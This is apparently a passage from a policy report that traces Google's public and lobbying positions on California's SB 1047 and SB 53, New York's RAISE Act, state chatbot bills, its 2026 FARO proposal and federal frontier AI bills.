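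The commitments do more to undermine claims that companies could not comply. Daylami told the committee that the bill contained "impossible pre-training requirements" and "unworkable post-training obligations", which is hard to reconcile with the testing and security measures that leading developers had already promised. But Daylami was speaking for CalChamber, not Google. Google's quoted words also did not dismiss the dangers as science fiction, as Chamber of Progress did. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The charge of inconsistency is therefore weaker against Google than against some of its allies, although Google did oppose this attempt to enforce precautions similar to those it had accepted in principle.

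Google's refusal to comment on the whistleblower protections is harder to explain, because none of its three main arguments was a reason to oppose them. Lofgren supported these protections while opposing most of the bill. Google's silence does not prove that it opposed them, though it may have had objections that it kept private. But it could have supported them without weakening its case against the rest of the bill.

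## What positions has Google taken on SB 53 and other state AI laws since?

Google does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed the year after the SB 1047 veto. It did ask the federal government in March 2025 to preempt state rules on frontier models. By 2026 it was backing chatbot bills in several states, and it said it had supported state laws on frontier safety but did not name any.

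### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, but for the second he could draw on a report from a group of experts Newsom convened after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the new bill a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

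The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects unreleased model weights. It must also publish a transparency report with every new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

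| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban; the developer explains how it assesses and reduces risks |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the developer says how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
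| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework and bars it from making materially false statements about it. The law doesn't set a required level of safety, so Google can choose its standard but then has to meet it. One drawback is that a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one that makes demanding promises and breaks them.

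SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. SB 1047 would have required Google to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for yearly audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own protocols. By September, lawmakers had removed the audits and the whistleblower protection for contractors, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff said these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Even $10 million would have been less than SB 1047's maximum penalty for a very expensive model.

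### Did Google oppose SB 53?

No primary source shows that Google took a position on SB 53. The committee's September summary listed Anthropic as a supporter, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents, and CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet as "oppose unless amended". It did not mention Google. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had come out only the week before.

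The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* reported that Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 but had stated a position on only one, which concerned online age verification. The article did not say whether SB 53 was among the other 16. According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both said they supported "responsible regulation" but had not endorsed the bill outright.

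The claim that Google opposed SB 53 therefore relies on the positions of its trade associations. Google belongs to Chamber of Progress, and in 2025 it reported paying CalChamber almost $100,000 for lobbying and TechNet $2,500. CalChamber would not discuss the payments with The Markup. But an association's position is a poor guide to what each member wants. Anthropic, a TechNet member in 2024, supported SB 53 while TechNet was demanding amendments.

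Google may have had little to object to in SB 53. Google DeepMind had already published a Frontier Safety Framework, and the bill left out the liability and shutdown rules that the industry had fought in 2024. This explanation is a guess, but Google had formally registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047 and could have done so again.

Google's silence does not prove that it stayed neutral. The same article in The Markup reported that Google campaigned against AB 566, a 2025 privacy bill, without taking a public position on it. The bill required web browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells websites not to share a user's personal data. In April, Google emailed small business owners, including one in Rhode Island, asking them to sign a petition against the bill. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a group Google helps fund. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal,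 who wrote the bill, learned about the emails from reporters.

Lowenthal later delayed AB 566's start to 2027 and added liability protections for browser companies, though he did not say who had asked for them. The bill threatened Google's advertising business much more directly than SB 53 threatened its AI business, so Google had less reason to run a hidden campaign against SB 53, and The Markup did not report one.

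### Asking Washington to override the states

Google made its clearest statement on state frontier laws on 13 March 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53, in reply to the Trump administration's request for ideas for a national AI plan. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It called this "properly a federal prerogative" and warned that fragmented rules would slow AI development. In a public summary, Google described the state rules as a "chaotic patchwork".

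Google's request to Congress named no bill, but SB 53 is clearly a state law that affects frontier models, so it would probably have been unenforceable if Congress had done what Google asked. The request is the closest Google came to opposing SB 53, although Google objected to states making such rules at all, regardless of what SB 53 required.

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had mostly asked California to wait for federal rules. Google was now asking for federal law to displace state rules. It wanted a national framework focused on security, with technical standards developed alongside industry, and it thought governments should regulate AI applications directly "only where demonstrably necessary". It also complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Google did not make clear in the submission whether it wanted a federal version of SB 53 or something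 much weaker.

The patchwork of state laws was still mostly a prediction in March 2025, since Newsom had vetoed the best-known state bill on frontier safety. The laws that followed were fairly similar. New York's governor borrowed heavily from SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that Illinois had adopted substantially the same core requirements as California and New York.

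Illinois's law still differs from California's in giving developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report most critical safety incidents, and in requiring outside audits. A company like Google can usually handle different deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Audits are a bigger burden, but a company has to arrange them whether one state requires them or all fifty do. The patchwork argument would be stronger if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's.

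### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill to prevent catastrophic risks from large AI models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lobbied heavily on it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending in the state on bills like this one. The spending shows that Alphabet cared about the bill, but it doesn't show what Alphabet asked lawmakers to do.

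Google's trade associations were more open about their opposition. CCIA (2025) urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that it would make developers liable for uses of their models that they could not control. Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same argument about misuse. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, also pressed for a veto, according to the National Law Review.

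Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul had crossed out the original text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with wording almost identical to SB 53. Sources told Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that her changes went further than Tech:NYC, a Google ally, had been asking for, and that the group preferred some of the original bill's language to SB 53's.

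Hochul signed the act in December 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York lawmakers then submitted an amendment to delay its start until January 2027, after lobbying by the technology industry. These reports document Google's lobbying but include no statement from the company for or against the act.

### Chatbot bills: support with exceptions

Google has, by contrast, taken positions on chatbot bills under its own name. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 that Google had publicly supported bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. They were part of a group of bills modelled on a new Oregon law. Such bills typically require chatbots to remind users that they are not human and to avoid encouraging suicidal thoughts, with extra rules for children.

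The three bills that Google supported were weaker than Oregon's law in several ways:

- They exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded products from companies such as Google and Meta.
- They limited victims' ability to take companies to court. The strictest bills in the wider group left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which the rules for children applied. Arizona's covered only account holders who were minors, so a child using a chatbot without an account might have had no extra protection.

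It is less clear how much of this was Google's work. A Google representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing on 18 March, but the company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in drafting the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill, though he described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report from September, said the company was pushing for loopholes in those laws.

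Privacy is a reasonable argument for limiting the rules on children. A company that must protect every minor has to find out which users are minors, and Bagchi argued that nobody can do this without invading users' privacy. Chamber of Progress thought that even Hawaii's wording might force companies to check ages. Google supported that bill anyway, so this is another case where the company and its association did not quite agree. But the privacy argument does not justify the exemption for chatbots inside other services, because a chatbot can harm a child wherever it appears.

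These bills were also much closer than SB 1047 to the regulation Google says it prefers, because they covered a particular use of AI and did not regulate how models are trained. Google's support for them is weak evidence of whether it would accept a state law on frontier safety.

### The 2026 proposal for a federal regulator

In June 2026, Google finally described the rules it wanted for frontier AI. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. This would be a private body funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives.

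Any company that had developed a frontier model would have to join the FARO. The threshold for a frontier model could at first be 10^26 operations, the figure used in SB 1047 and SB 53, although Google thought this a crude measure and wanted to replace it with one based on what models can do. Members would publish safety frameworks and follow them, and an independent auditor would check every year that they had done so. Before releasing a materially new model, a company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards. Once good technical standards existed, auditors could begin to judge the safety of the models themselves.

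Much of this, including the annual audits, resembles the bill Google had opposed two years earlier. The proposal goes further than SB 53, which lost its audit requirement in the summer of 2025. Google said recent advances in areas like cybersecurity and biology had shown the need for safeguards on the most advanced models. This was a marked change of tone from its complaint about excessive attention to risk.

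But the proposal leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that gave outsiders the most power over developers. It does not give attorneys general the right to sue after a catastrophe. Audit reports would go to the FARO in confidence, whereas SB 1047 required companies to publish redacted copies. Under the proposal, a company could also respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and industry representatives would help run the regulator. Google argued that such a body could pay market salaries and keep up with the technology, which is an advantage over an ordinary government agency. However, the companies paying for the regulator could have too much influence over its rules, and the supervising agency would need enough expertise of its own to notice.

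Google also wrote that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks" and measures such as incident reporting. This description fits SB 53, but Google did not name the legislation or say when it supported it. It may have meant SB 53, the rewritten RAISE Act or another bill, and it may have given its support privately or after a bill had passed. The statement is good evidence that Google now wants to be seen as a supporter of such laws, but it is not enough to show that Google helped SB 53 pass.

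Google took a milder position on federal power than it had in 2025. It said that Washington should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security matters, and in its chapter on frontier models it did not ask outright for preemption. A federal lead could mean a single set of national rules, or it could mean a national minimum that states may exceed, which would leave SB 53 in force.

The proposal also shows the risk of treating an association's views as Google's. On 5 June, CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked the governor of Illinois to veto that state's frontier safety bill, mainly because of its audit requirements. The same month, Google recommended annual audits. According to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*, OpenAI and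 Anthropic supported the bill, and Google did not immediately reply to a request for comment. Google might have accepted confidential audits under a federal body while disliking the Illinois version, but it has not said so. Illinois enacted the bill.

### The federal bills in December 2026

In June 2026, a draft bill in Congress came close to what Google had requested in 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

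Binding federal rules made little progress after that. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described how Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with President Trump.

By early December there were three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would grant that power without setting general safety standards for every developer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models'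 unintended actions harm third parties.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so Google would still have to comply with SB 53 wherever it was stricter than federal law. Google does not appear to have responded publicly to any of them. It had proposed an industry-funded body, the FARO, and suggested the Commerce Department as one possible supervisor, but a government regulator that could block releases would be much stronger than the FARO.
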